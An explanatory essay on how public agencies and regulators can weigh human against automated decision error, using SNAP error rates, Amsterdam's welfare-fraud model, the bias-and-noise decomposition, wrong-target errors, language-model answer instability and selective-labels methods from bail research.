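# How regulators should weigh human and automated decision error under uncertainty

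## What is being compared, and by whom

A benefits agency has to decide whether each household that applies qualifies and how much to pay it. Caseworkers get some of these decisions wrong. The agency could use an automated decision system, which is software that makes decisions or recommends them to caseworkers, but it would get some wrong too. Tax offices, licensing boards, courts that set bail, inspectorates and safety regulators face versions of the same choice, and many now use such systems alongside their staff. Weighing human error against automated error is partly a statistical problem, but it is also a legal one, because a legislature gave the job to a particular body and expects that body to do it.

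American states now face the choice over the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), a federal benefit that states administer for roughly 36 million people. Under the existing process, the national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026), which oversees the programme. The rate includes overpayments and underpayments but leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away. Most payment errors are unintentional, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*, which cites complicated rules and changes in households' circumstances. USDA measures refusals separately, and in fiscal year 2023 there was some fault in 44.5% of the cases where a state had denied, ended or suspended a household's benefits. The fault could be in the decision, the procedure, the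 notice or the timing, so this figure is not the rate of wrongful refusals.

Under a 2025 tax and spending law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs themselves, and several have bought software to bring the rate down. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls these systems untested. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, looks for inconsistencies in a case before approval. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), a senior official told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, and that about 1,500 case reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or roughly $100 per case read. Suzanne Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, in Newsweek, attributes the same $150,000 to all 17,500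 reviews, which would be less than $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case that has nothing wrong with it, so the errors it catches cannot be compared with the errors it makes.

### Using automation and judging it

Michigan's department uses software in decisions that the law assigns to it. Other public bodies judge automation that someone else builds and runs. A vehicle regulator decides whether a driverless car may carry passengers on public roads, and a medical regulator decides whether software that reads scans may go on sale. One body can do both. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, imagine a system that automatically determines who receives a commercial pilot's licence. An aviation authority that adopted it would be automating its own decisions, while the same authority judges a manufacturer's system when it certifies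 an autopilot.

Much of the error calculation is the same whether a public body is automating its own decisions or regulating other organizations' products, but its position differs. An agency that automates its own work holds the case files, can go back to using staff, and owes each claimant a lawful decision. A regulator of cars or devices often depends on the manufacturer for test data and has to compare the system with drivers or doctors it does not employ. A single approval may also cover every unit of that model.

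### Rules, statistical models and language models

The oldest automated systems apply fixed rules. A programmer turns statute and policy into instructions such as "if income exceeds this limit, refuse", and the program always gives the same answer to the same inputs. The typical mistake is a wrong rule, which affects every case it covers. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado benefits system with over 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law. An Arkansas system for allocating home care cut an amputee's hours because he had no "foot problems".

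A statistical model gets its rule from past cases. *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, which Coglianese wrote for a US federal body that studies administrative procedure, describes machine learning as finding patterns in large amounts of data without a person specifying the form of the model or its key variables. People still have to set the goal with mathematical precision. The output is often a score. Amsterdam built such a model to screen welfare applications, and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports later tested it. According to the newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model combined 15 pieces of information about each applicant into a risk score, and a score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator.

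Such a model will be wrong about some people even when it works as its designers intended, because two applicants can match on all 15 points and differ on something else that matters to the decision. It can also reproduce the misjudgements of the caseworkers whose past decisions it learned from, and it can fail when new cases stop resembling old ones. Coglianese and Lai call such models "brittle" and give the example of an economic forecasting model that does well in stable years but fails to predict how a pandemic affects employment.

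Large language models are statistical too, but they learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they answer in prose. They can summarise a policy manual or pull facts out of a letter. Their best-known mistake is hallucination, a fluent and specific but false statement, such as a reference to an eligibility rule that does not exist. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) warns that people could lose essential benefits if a machine makes a mistake about their eligibility. It also reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini, a large language model, on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. A language model can also answer the same question differently when it is reworded, while a fixed-rule program gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same.

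Agencies often combine types of automated system. MiCARA, for instance, uses AI alongside rules-based indicators, so an incorrect flag could come from either part, and the remedy would depend on which one produced it.

### Who decides the case

Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case, while under decision support the system recommends and a person decides. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, came close to full automation. Between 2013 and 2015 it sent automated messages to tens of thousands of residents accusing them of taking payments wrongfully. Blake reports that a later state review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93% involved no fraud. With MiCARA, the state insists that an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. Government Executive (2026) describes a lighter form of decision support, in which a caseworker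 asks a tool how a change in a client's income might affect benefits and gets a plain-language answer with sources. The caseworker then decides eligibility without a recommendation on the case as a whole.

Some systems fall between human and automated decision-making. Coglianese and Lai distinguish software that provides an input to a human decision, software that sets a default which stands unless a person overrides it, and software that makes the final decision. A default amounts to full automation in any case that nobody reviews.

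Whether a model only supports a decision also depends on which decision is meant. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department told the press that staff will always decide the selected cases. That makes the model decision support for the payment decision. But the review itself is a burden. In Amsterdam, an investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home before anyone had ruled on the benefit. The Dutch government's algorithm register records that an employee checked the label the model gave each application during the city's 2023 pilot. How far the model alone determined who would be investigated depends on how closely that employee checked.

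There are then three arrangements to compare: the human alone, the human with the system, and the system alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares all three. An agency cannot infer how well the human will perform with the system from how well each performs alone, because accurate advice does not help a decision-maker who ignores it, or who ignores it in the wrong cases. In a bail trial analysed in the paper, the judge's decision differed from the software's recommendation in about 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it, and still in about 25% of those where the judge had. A vendor's accuracy figure usually describes the system alone. An agency that plans to keep its caseworkers needs separate figures for caseworkers with and without the tool.

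### Wrong in two directions

A decision-maker can act against someone who should have been left alone, or fail to act when action was needed. Statisticians call the first mistake a false positive and the second a false negative. "Positive" here means that the agency found a problem and acted on it, which is a bad outcome for the claimant.

| | The claimant is eligible | The claimant is not eligible |
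|---|---|---|
| **The agency refuses** | False positive | Correct refusal |
| **The agency pays** | Correct payment | False negative |

The same table works for investigations, with "nothing to find" and "something to find" as the column headings. It also works for product regulation, where refusing a safe device is a false positive and approving a dangerous one is a false negative.

The number of false positives a process produces depends on both its accuracy and the base rate, the share of all cases in which action is due. Suppose a checker, human or machine, flags 80% of the applications that contain a problem and mistakenly flags 20% of those that do not. If half of 10,000 applications contain a problem, the checker flags 4,000 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so four flags in five are right. If only 7% contain a problem, the same checker flags 560 correctly and 1,860 wrongly, so fewer than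 one flag in four is right. Its error rates have not changed, but it now checks many more applications that have no problem and could be flagged by mistake. In general, with base rate p, detection rate s and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, more than 50% of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas its caseworkers had been flagging only around 7% of people on benefits. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them leading to rejection. In the pilot, investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a real problem barely changed from the old process, and the city shelved the project in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports is cautious about the cause but says the pattern of errors suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low, which would be unsurprising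 given the mismatch in base rates.

A success rate is of little use in judging how well cases are chosen unless the base rate is also known. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group, found that only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error. The rest burden the people under review without finding one. Whether this reflects poor selection depends on how common errors are among all claims. If one claim in ten contained an error, 21% would be about twice the rate expected from random selection, but if one in five did, it would be barely better than random.

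Anyone who reports an error rate should also state the denominator. In the results for Amsterdam's original model, 39.6% of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, against 33.3% of those on non-Dutch applicants, which makes the model look harder on the Dutch. But among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 25.9% of the Dutch and 43.9% of the non-Dutch, which makes it look harder on the non-Dutch. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because the groups have different base rates. The published rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch were labelled "investigation worthy". People assigned those labels, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the base rates may also contain human error.

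### Two starting points

Suppose an agency had all these numbers for all three arrangements. Legal scholars disagree about how much that would settle.

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out that officials forget things, get tired, have racial prejudices and fall into groupthink. They argue that government already runs on human "algorithms", which are hard to inspect and often go wrong, so the question for public administration is whether human or machine algorithms will work better. Coglianese makes the same point in his framework when he says that the alternative to software is never a perfect decision-maker. But Coglianese and Lai tell agencies to avoid machine learning unless they have adequate resources, a precisely stated goal, enough data, and data that fit the people the system will be applied to. An agency that meets these conditions must then test whether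 the system improves on the status quo for the task, for the people directly affected and for society. How much accuracy matters depends on the task. They think the postal service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for much lower costs, but they view the same trade differently when the task is spotting safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

Legislatures give agencies power, on the usual account, because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. Calo and Citron argue that an agency undercuts this justification when it adopts a system that it does not understand and that leaves little room for discretion. Arkansas officials, for example, admitted in litigation that they did not know how their home-care system worked. Calo and Citron would still allow technology in government, but they want agencies to choose tools that strengthen the qualities that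 justify their power.

The Arkansas system would be hard to justify under either approach. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who fought it in court, told Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts in care would be, so it could hardly have shown that the software improved on the nurses whose assessments it replaced. The harder case is a system that measurably reduces error but that nobody in the agency can explain in detail. Coglianese and Lai think an agency can probably meet its duty to give reasons by describing in general terms how such a system works and what data it uses, and they give heavy weight to the reduction in error. Calo and Citron would still require the agency to show that it was supplying the expertise and judgement for which the legislature created it.

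## What counts as an error: bias, noise and the wrong rule

A false positive rate does not show what caused the mistakes. One office may refuse too many claimants because all its staff are slightly too strict, and another because its staff disagree so much that the result depends on who decides the claim. A third may apply its standard accurately and consistently but refuse the wrong people because the standard itself is mistaken.

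### Two parts of total error

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separate the first two causes in their book *Noise* (2021). Take one case with a correct answer and let several officials judge it separately. Each official's error is the judgement minus the correct answer. Bias is the average of those errors. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, and the authors measure it as the standard deviation of the errors, which is larger the more widely they spread around their average. Squaring each error and averaging the squares gives the mean squared error, a standard measure of total error. The three quantities fit together exactly:

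mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To see why, we can write each error as the bias b plus a remainder n. The remainders average zero because b is the average error. The square of b + n is b² + 2bn + n². When we average this over all the officials, the middle term is zero, which leaves b² plus the average of n², which is noise squared.

Suppose the law entitles a household to $300 a month.

| | What it awards | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
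|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office A** | $240 half the time, $360 half the time | $0 | $60 | 3,600 |
| **Office B** | $240 every time | −$60 | $0 | 3,600 |

The offices have the same total error. Office A looks better in the accounts because its overpayments and underpayments cancel out, but one household is still $60 short and another may have to pay $60 back. A legislature might not agree with either of the value judgments built into the formula, which treats an overpayment as exactly as bad as an underpayment of the same size, and one error of $120 as equal to four errors of $60.

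The equation also works for yes-or-no decisions if a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If an applicant is eligible and 80% of officials would grant the claim, the average error is −0.2, so bias squared is 0.04. Noise squared is 0.16, and the two sum to 0.20, the applicant's chance of a wrongful refusal.

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, which it would need to measure bias. *Noise*, as quoted in Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), says that several judgements of the same problem are enough. It recommends a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to staff who do the same job and compares their judgements. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* discusses an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, when the actual figure was about 55%.

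### How much officials differ

Asylum decisions in the United States vary widely from judge to judge. According to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), a report from the nonpartisan data research project TRAC, the most lenient judge in the San Francisco immigration court granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over roughly six years, and the strictest in 4.8%. In New York City, the figures were 92.4% and 2.6%.

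These judges decided different cases, so comparing them depends on random assignment. TRAC argues that if a court assigns cases at random, every judge with enough of them gets a roughly equal mix of strong and weak claims. Chance differences in that mix cannot explain gaps this large. A judge who decided 100 cases by tossing a coin would nearly always grant between 40% and 60% of them.

Still, some of the gap probably has innocent causes. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) warns that denial rates also depend on the types of case a judge hears, whether the applicants are detained, and current policy. The national grant rate fell from over 50% earlier in the Biden administration to 19.2% in August 2025, so a judge who heard most of her cases in 2022 would look more lenient than an identical colleague appointed later. The published ranges also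 compare the two most extreme judges in each court, who differ far more than a typical pair.

Grant rates also miss some of the noise. Two judges who each grant half of the same set of cases could disagree about every one. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, distinguishes differences in "level", where one judge is stricter than another, from differences in "pattern", where one judge doubts claims based on depression but accepts chronic pain and another does the reverse. He adds that mood can make a judge's own decisions inconsistent. Caseload figures mostly capture differences in level.

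By June 2026 immigration judges were denying 94% of asylum cases. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. When judges deny nearly every case, their decisions can't differ much from one another, so noise must be low whether or not the denials are right.

Current evidence of this kind is harder to find for disability benefits. Coglianese and Lai note that US disability decisions "differ markedly" between officials, but they rely on data from 2011. A recent Polish experiment is smaller but better controlled, because everyone in a group worked from the same case descriptions. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave 18 physicians and 17 psychologists ten fictional descriptions each of people with conditions such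 as autism and ADHD. The experts rated how well each person functioned and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term help, a finding that can qualify someone for substantial support under Polish law.

Physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but on average physicians found a need for help in 3.67 cases out of ten and psychologists in 5.35. With 35 volunteers, the size of that gap is uncertain. The interviews suggest it arose because the experts read the legal test differently, not because of mood or carelessness. The law asks whether someone can meet their "basic life needs" without help. Most physicians took that to mean self-care such as eating and dressing, while most psychologists included communication and relationships.

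### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that automation can deal with all of this variation at once. The argument has four steps:

1. Officials reach different results in the same case, and nobody wants them to.
2. This variation causes errors, and it treats like cases unequally.
3. An algorithm gives the same answer every time, so it is not noisy.
4. An agency that uses an algorithm in place of officials therefore removes one whole source of error.

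Sunstein accepts that algorithms can encode discrimination, either from their data or from what an agency uses them to predict. In the 2023 interview he also attaches conditions, saying that agencies should consider algorithms where officials are error-prone and the algorithm is less so, or where the algorithm makes no mistakes about the law.

The asylum figures support the first two steps, even after allowing generously for differences in caseload. If two judges give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them is wrong.

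The third step is less secure. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but raises two problems with it, measurement error and non-deterministic systems. Measurement error affects even the simplest program. If one clerk records a claimant's irregular work as 20 hours a week and another records it as 25, a fixed rule will treat the two entries differently, and noise in the data entry will still make the claimant's result depend on who opened the file.

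Fixed-rule programs are deterministic, and a fixed statistical model should be too. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) treats a 0% rate of changed answers as guaranteed by such a design, with no need for statistical testing. Large language models have no such guarantee. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one, summarised the facts and the arguments on each side, and asked three models which party should win. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, with the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is, set to zero.

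Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave each argument. Nobody outside the companies can be sure why this happens at zero temperature, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest rounding. Computers round off long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order, or on a different machine, can change the last digits. If two candidate words are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

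Hardware can affect who gets which decision. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports that switching one language model to a faster, less precise number format reversed some of its decisions, and that the people affected differed between two graphics cards. Of the people whose decision changed on at least one card, only 38% had it change on both.

The 2025 legal study used models that are now old and deliberately hard questions, but the problem persists in newer models. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models did not reproduce their own assessments of device documents. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 checked five times on the same day whether a study met a requirement for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In two runs, it cited different studies in the same document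 and reached opposite conclusions. In the other three, it answered that it could not determine whether the requirement was met.

On simpler tasks, models can be very stable. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compared five runs for each of 12 models, and the lowest agreement was 95.54%. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), where models checked whether instructions had been followed, verdicts agreed 99.80% of the time, but the stated reasoning differed between runs, which would matter to an agency that has to explain its refusals. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent the same 50 items twice to five models that return a choice with a probability attached, and four of them made the same choice on each item both times.

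The most likely explanation for such different results is the share of borderline cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one model graded a set of answers five times and changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of items, all of which it gave a probability within ten points of 50%. An agency with mostly clear-cut cases would see few reversals, while a tribunal that hears only disputed cases could see many.

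Claimants also describe the same circumstances in different words. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only surface features of a text, such as punctuation or informal phrasing. A GPT model reversed about 2% of its verdicts with realistic amounts of one type of alteration, and a Llama model reversed 12% when the text included colloquial particles. A system that always gives the same verdict on identical text can therefore still treat two claimants in identical circumstances differently.

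None of this shows that language models are noisier than officials. The Blair-Stanek and Van Durme study used only questions on which three judges had failed to agree, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement between people than between models on questions of legal interpretation. A model's noise is also easier to measure, because an agency can give it the same case 20 times in an afternoon, whereas a caseworker who recognises a file will tend to repeat her earlier answer. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* advises agency staff to prompt a model more than once, since different answers reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide. The third step of Sunstein's argument should be weakened to say that automation usually reduces noise, by an amount that the agency has to measure on its own cases.

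The fourth step has a separate weakness, because removing noise reduces total error only if bias does not rise enough to offset the reduction in noise. Suppose Office A replaces its staff with software that always pays $70 too little. Its noise falls to zero, but its mean squared error rises from 3,600 to 4,900.

Removing noise from yes-or-no decisions also changes the average. It reduces errors where most officials would decide correctly and increases them where most would decide wrongly. Suppose an agency installs software that always does what most officials would do. If 20% of officials would wrongly refuse a certain kind of claimant, the software cuts wrongful refusals of those claimants from 20% to zero. But if 70% would wrongly refuse them, the software raises the figure to 100%, and those claimants lose the chance of reaching an official who would have approved them.

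Coglianese and Lai see an advantage even in consistent mistakes, because one shared algorithm may be easier to correct than the habits of a large staff. This is a good reason to prefer Office B to Office A, but only if somebody notices the $60 error.

### The wrong target or the wrong rule

Some mistakes are hard to notice because the system works exactly as specified. Suppose a programmer leaves a housing deduction out of the specification, so it gives a household's entitlement as $260 a month when the law gives $300. The software pays $260 every time. Testers who compare its output with the specification find no bias or noise, but the household loses $40 a month.

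The error equation can detect a mistaken or unlawful specification only if the tester uses the lawful amount as the correct answer. The gap between an award and the lawful amount combines the gap between the award and the specification with the gap between the specification and the law. Ordinary software testing measures the first. An error in the second is a wrong-target or wrong-rule error, meaning that the system followed its specification but the specification was mistaken or unlawful.

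The best-known example of a wrong target comes from American health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's future cost. Cost looked like a reasonable substitute for need, since sick people generally need more treatment, and hospitals already had cost data in their records.

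The algorithm selected patients for extra help by predicting their healthcare costs. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so predicted cost badly understated their need. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

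More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the model would still have predicted cost rather than health. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health. Public bodies can also train a model on a substitute for the outcome they care about, as Amsterdam did when it trained its welfare model on labels that staff had chosen.

A wrong rule is an instruction that misstates the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income in a way the law did not permit. An agency may fail to find such an error by itself. Calo and Citron report that in the Arkansas home-care litigation, the agency and its partners admitted under cross-examination that they had missed errors the claimants uncovered, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them.

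A language model can adopt a rule that nobody has written down. Wodziński and his co-authors also put their disability cases to seven models, which granted support about as often as the physicians did and significantly less often than the psychologists. When asked to define "basic life needs", most of the models gave the physicians' narrower reading, and only two mentioned psychological or social needs. If a disability board relied on these models, its decisions would probably become more uniform, but they would also settle a disputed point of law against claimants whose main difficulty is communication. The researchers gave the models no guidance on the legal test. A prompt that spelled out the broader reading might change the results, but someone at the agency would first have to realise that the test can be read in more than one way.

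### Unlawful decisions and legitimate discretion

A decision can be lawful even if the prediction behind it turns out to be wrong. A judge who applies the correct test to the evidence and releases a defendant has broken no rule if the defendant then fails to appear in court. An accurate prediction can also lead to an unlawful decision. If a statute entitles a claimant to benefits based on her present income, an agency cannot lawfully refuse her because a model correctly predicts that she will under-report her earnings next year.

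Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish a judge's prediction from the decision, which may also depend on deterrence or retribution. Turning a risk score into a category also requires a value judgement, because data cannot determine whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high risk. They point out that later arrests and missed court dates give fairly clear benchmarks for predictions, while the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. An agency may therefore have precise figures for its forecasting errors but none for its legal errors, unless lawyers check the rule and a sample of the decisions made under it.

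Not every difference between officials counts as noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that the word applies to unwanted variation, mainly in organisations that aim to give consistent answers. He would not want team members with different expertise to make identical judgements. Polish disability boards bring together physicians, psychologists, educators and social workers, and their different views of a case are a reason to have a board. But a claimant can fairly object if the board's final decision depends on which members sat that day.

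Judges often defend variation in sentencing as part of doing justice. The United States introduced binding federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s and made them advisory in 2005. According to Kahneman, noise then returned to roughly its earlier level, and the judges were happier. The error equation cannot show who was right because it does not apply to evaluative judgements, where a true value is hard to define, according to a passage Hai-Jew quotes from the book. An audit could still measure how far judges differ on the same file. A practical test is whether the authority could give two people a reason for treating them differently, such as new evidence or a change in policy, other than which judge decided each case.

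It is difficult to tell from outside whether variation in judges' decisions is error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges can respond to facts missing from the recorded data, such as a defendant's remorse, and also to irrelevant things, such as their own fatigue. Both appear in outcome data as unexplained variation. Software that uses only the recorded data removes the effects of both, so an agency that counts all the removed variation as noise will overstate the benefit.

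## How to compare human and automated decisions fairly

Suppose an agency's caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of eligible claimants, and a vendor reports that its software wrongly refuses 5%. The agency cannot tell which decides better, because the vendor may have tested the software on easier claims or set it to approve nearly everyone. A fair comparison uses the same cases, objective and approval rate for both. The software should also be compared with the process the agency actually runs, including appeals, rather than with an ideal caseworker.

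### Putting people and software on the same footing

Comparing error rates can mislead when people and software handle cases of different difficulty. Suppose caseworkers are more accurate than software on all claims, getting 2% of simple claims and 15% of complicated ones wrong, while the software gets 3% and 20% wrong. If the agency gives the simple claims to the software and the complicated ones to its caseworkers, the software's recorded error rate will be 3% and the caseworkers' will be 15%. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers can mislead in the same way if only the humans drive in bad weather.

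A fair comparison uses the same cases for human and automated decisions but doesn't require both to use the same information. A judge may learn things in the courtroom that a risk score leaves out, and may also be distracted there. Both are part of human decision-making, so the comparison should include them.

The objective used to score decisions matters because officials often have several. A researcher who scores a sentencing judge only on reoffending will count some of her deliberate choices as mistakes, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss as the "omitted payoff" problem. This is one reason so many researchers study bail, where the law in some places requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial (either is called pretrial misconduct). Even with a single objective, accuracy can be a poor measure of success. If fewer than 5%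 of defendants would reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time.

The release rates have to match too. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and six of them (10%) commit misconduct, while an algorithm would release 80, of whom 12 (15%) would commit misconduct. These rates can't be compared directly, because the algorithm releases 20 more people, and they are the riskiest of the 80. If only five of its 60 lowest-risk defendants would commit misconduct, it ranks defendants better than the judge does. How many to release is a separate choice about which error is worse, and a court can change the number by moving the algorithm's risk threshold.

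A fair comparison should count the errors that remain after appeals, since appeals correct some wrong decisions. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 100 eligible claimants and appeals correct 40 of those refusals, leaving 60. Suppose software would wrongly refuse only 80 of the same claimants. If appeals corrected the same share of its refusals, 48 would remain. But if its refusal letters were so vague that only ten claimants won an appeal, 70 would remain, ten more than with caseworkers.

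Laboratory studies often use an unrealistic human baseline. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments in which members of the public predicted reoffending from short written descriptions. In one, the participants did fairly well compared with the software, but they were told after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges don't get this feedback, and people did considerably worse in studies without it. The descriptions also contained only consistent, relevant facts, whereas judges have to deal with police reports, victim statements and unstructured clinical assessments.

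### The selective labels problem

In real cases, some of the outcomes needed for this comparison do not exist. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and seven of them commit misconduct, the misconduct rate among those released is 10%. There is no such outcome for the 30 she detains.

A judge releases 70 people, and 10% of them commit misconduct. An algorithm would also release 70 people, including 60 of those the judge released, five of whom commit misconduct. The judge detained the other ten, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released. If none would have, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 5 in 70, or about 7%. If all ten would have, it would be 15 in 70, or about 21%. The judge's 10% lies between the two, so the data cannot show which did better.

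This is the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes it to evaluators collecting their data under the same decision system they hope to improve. It affects many decisions besides bail. A benefits agency that investigates only suspicious claims never learns how many of the other claims contain errors, and a licensing board cannot observe how the applicants it refused would have performed.

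The judge may have detained some of the ten defendants because they threatened a witness in the courtroom. If so, those defendants would be more dangerous than other people with the same scores, and assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with similar scores would make the algorithm look safer than it is. Under that assumption, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be about 8%, because five of the 60 committed misconduct, and this would be lower than the judge's rate.

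Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, work out the size of this mistake. Consider everyone whose score is low enough for the algorithm to release them. In words, their formula is:

selection bias = misconduct rate if judges released all of these people − misconduct rate among those whom judges did release

The bias is zero if judges' decisions about these people are unrelated to how they would behave. If judges are good at spotting danger, the bias is positive, and the shortcut overstates the algorithm's performance by that amount. If judges react to misleading cues, the bias can be negative.

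Some researchers assume that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same risk score, and acknowledge the limitation of this shortcut. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one example, Stevenson and Doleac's (2024) study of sentencing in Virginia. Its simulation suggests that following the state's algorithm would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. The true increase would be larger if Virginia's judges knew something about those prisoners that the score did not capture.

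Another option is to make no assumption and calculate the best and worst cases, as with the ten defendants above. When Angelova and colleagues tried this for a large American city, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### How lenient judges fill the gap

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so the people a strict judge detains resemble some of those a lenient judge releases. What happened after the lenient judge's releases helps show what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released.

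Suppose three judges have the following records with defendants whose scores are low enough for the algorithm to release them.

| | Share the judge releases | Misconduct rate among those released |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict judge** | 70% | 9% |
| **Middling judge** | 80% | 10% |
| **Lenient judge** | 90% | 11% |

The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten points of extra leniency. If the pattern continues, a judge who released all of these defendants would have a misconduct rate of 12%. The algorithm would release all of them, so its estimated misconduct rate is also 12%.

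Angelova and colleagues repeat this calculation at many score cut-offs. For each judge, they can then find the cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share of all defendants as she does, and compare the two:

effect of the judge's discretion = her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at her release rate

A positive result means a judge's departures from the algorithm make decisions less accurate. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants but releases more or fewer of them scores zero, so the measure does not penalise leniency or strictness. Finally, the researchers count how many judges do better and worse than the algorithm, after allowing for chance in each judge's figures.

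The method is weakest where it extrapolates from the most lenient judge's release rate to 100%. The people even that judge detains may be far more dangerous than the trend suggests. Angelova and colleagues therefore tried several ways of extending the line, including one that stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated limits for everyone else. The results were similar.

### Algorithms against clinicians and judges

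Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas long before courts used risk scores. The formulas are usually more accurate, but not by much. In a 2024 article quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Sunstein reports that in the median study the formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. In 100,000 decisions at those rates, the formula would make 5,000 fewer mistakes but still get 27,000 wrong. Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Sunstein also describes a competition in which 160 teams used years of detailed data on families to predict how the families would be faring when a child turned 15. For single events, such as whether a parent had lost a job, the best algorithms were only slightly better than guessing.

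The best-known comparison with judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and used differences in judges' leniency to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, following the model in simulations could either cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

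The judges' main weakness was with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, and tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses. A model that Kleinberg and his colleagues trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

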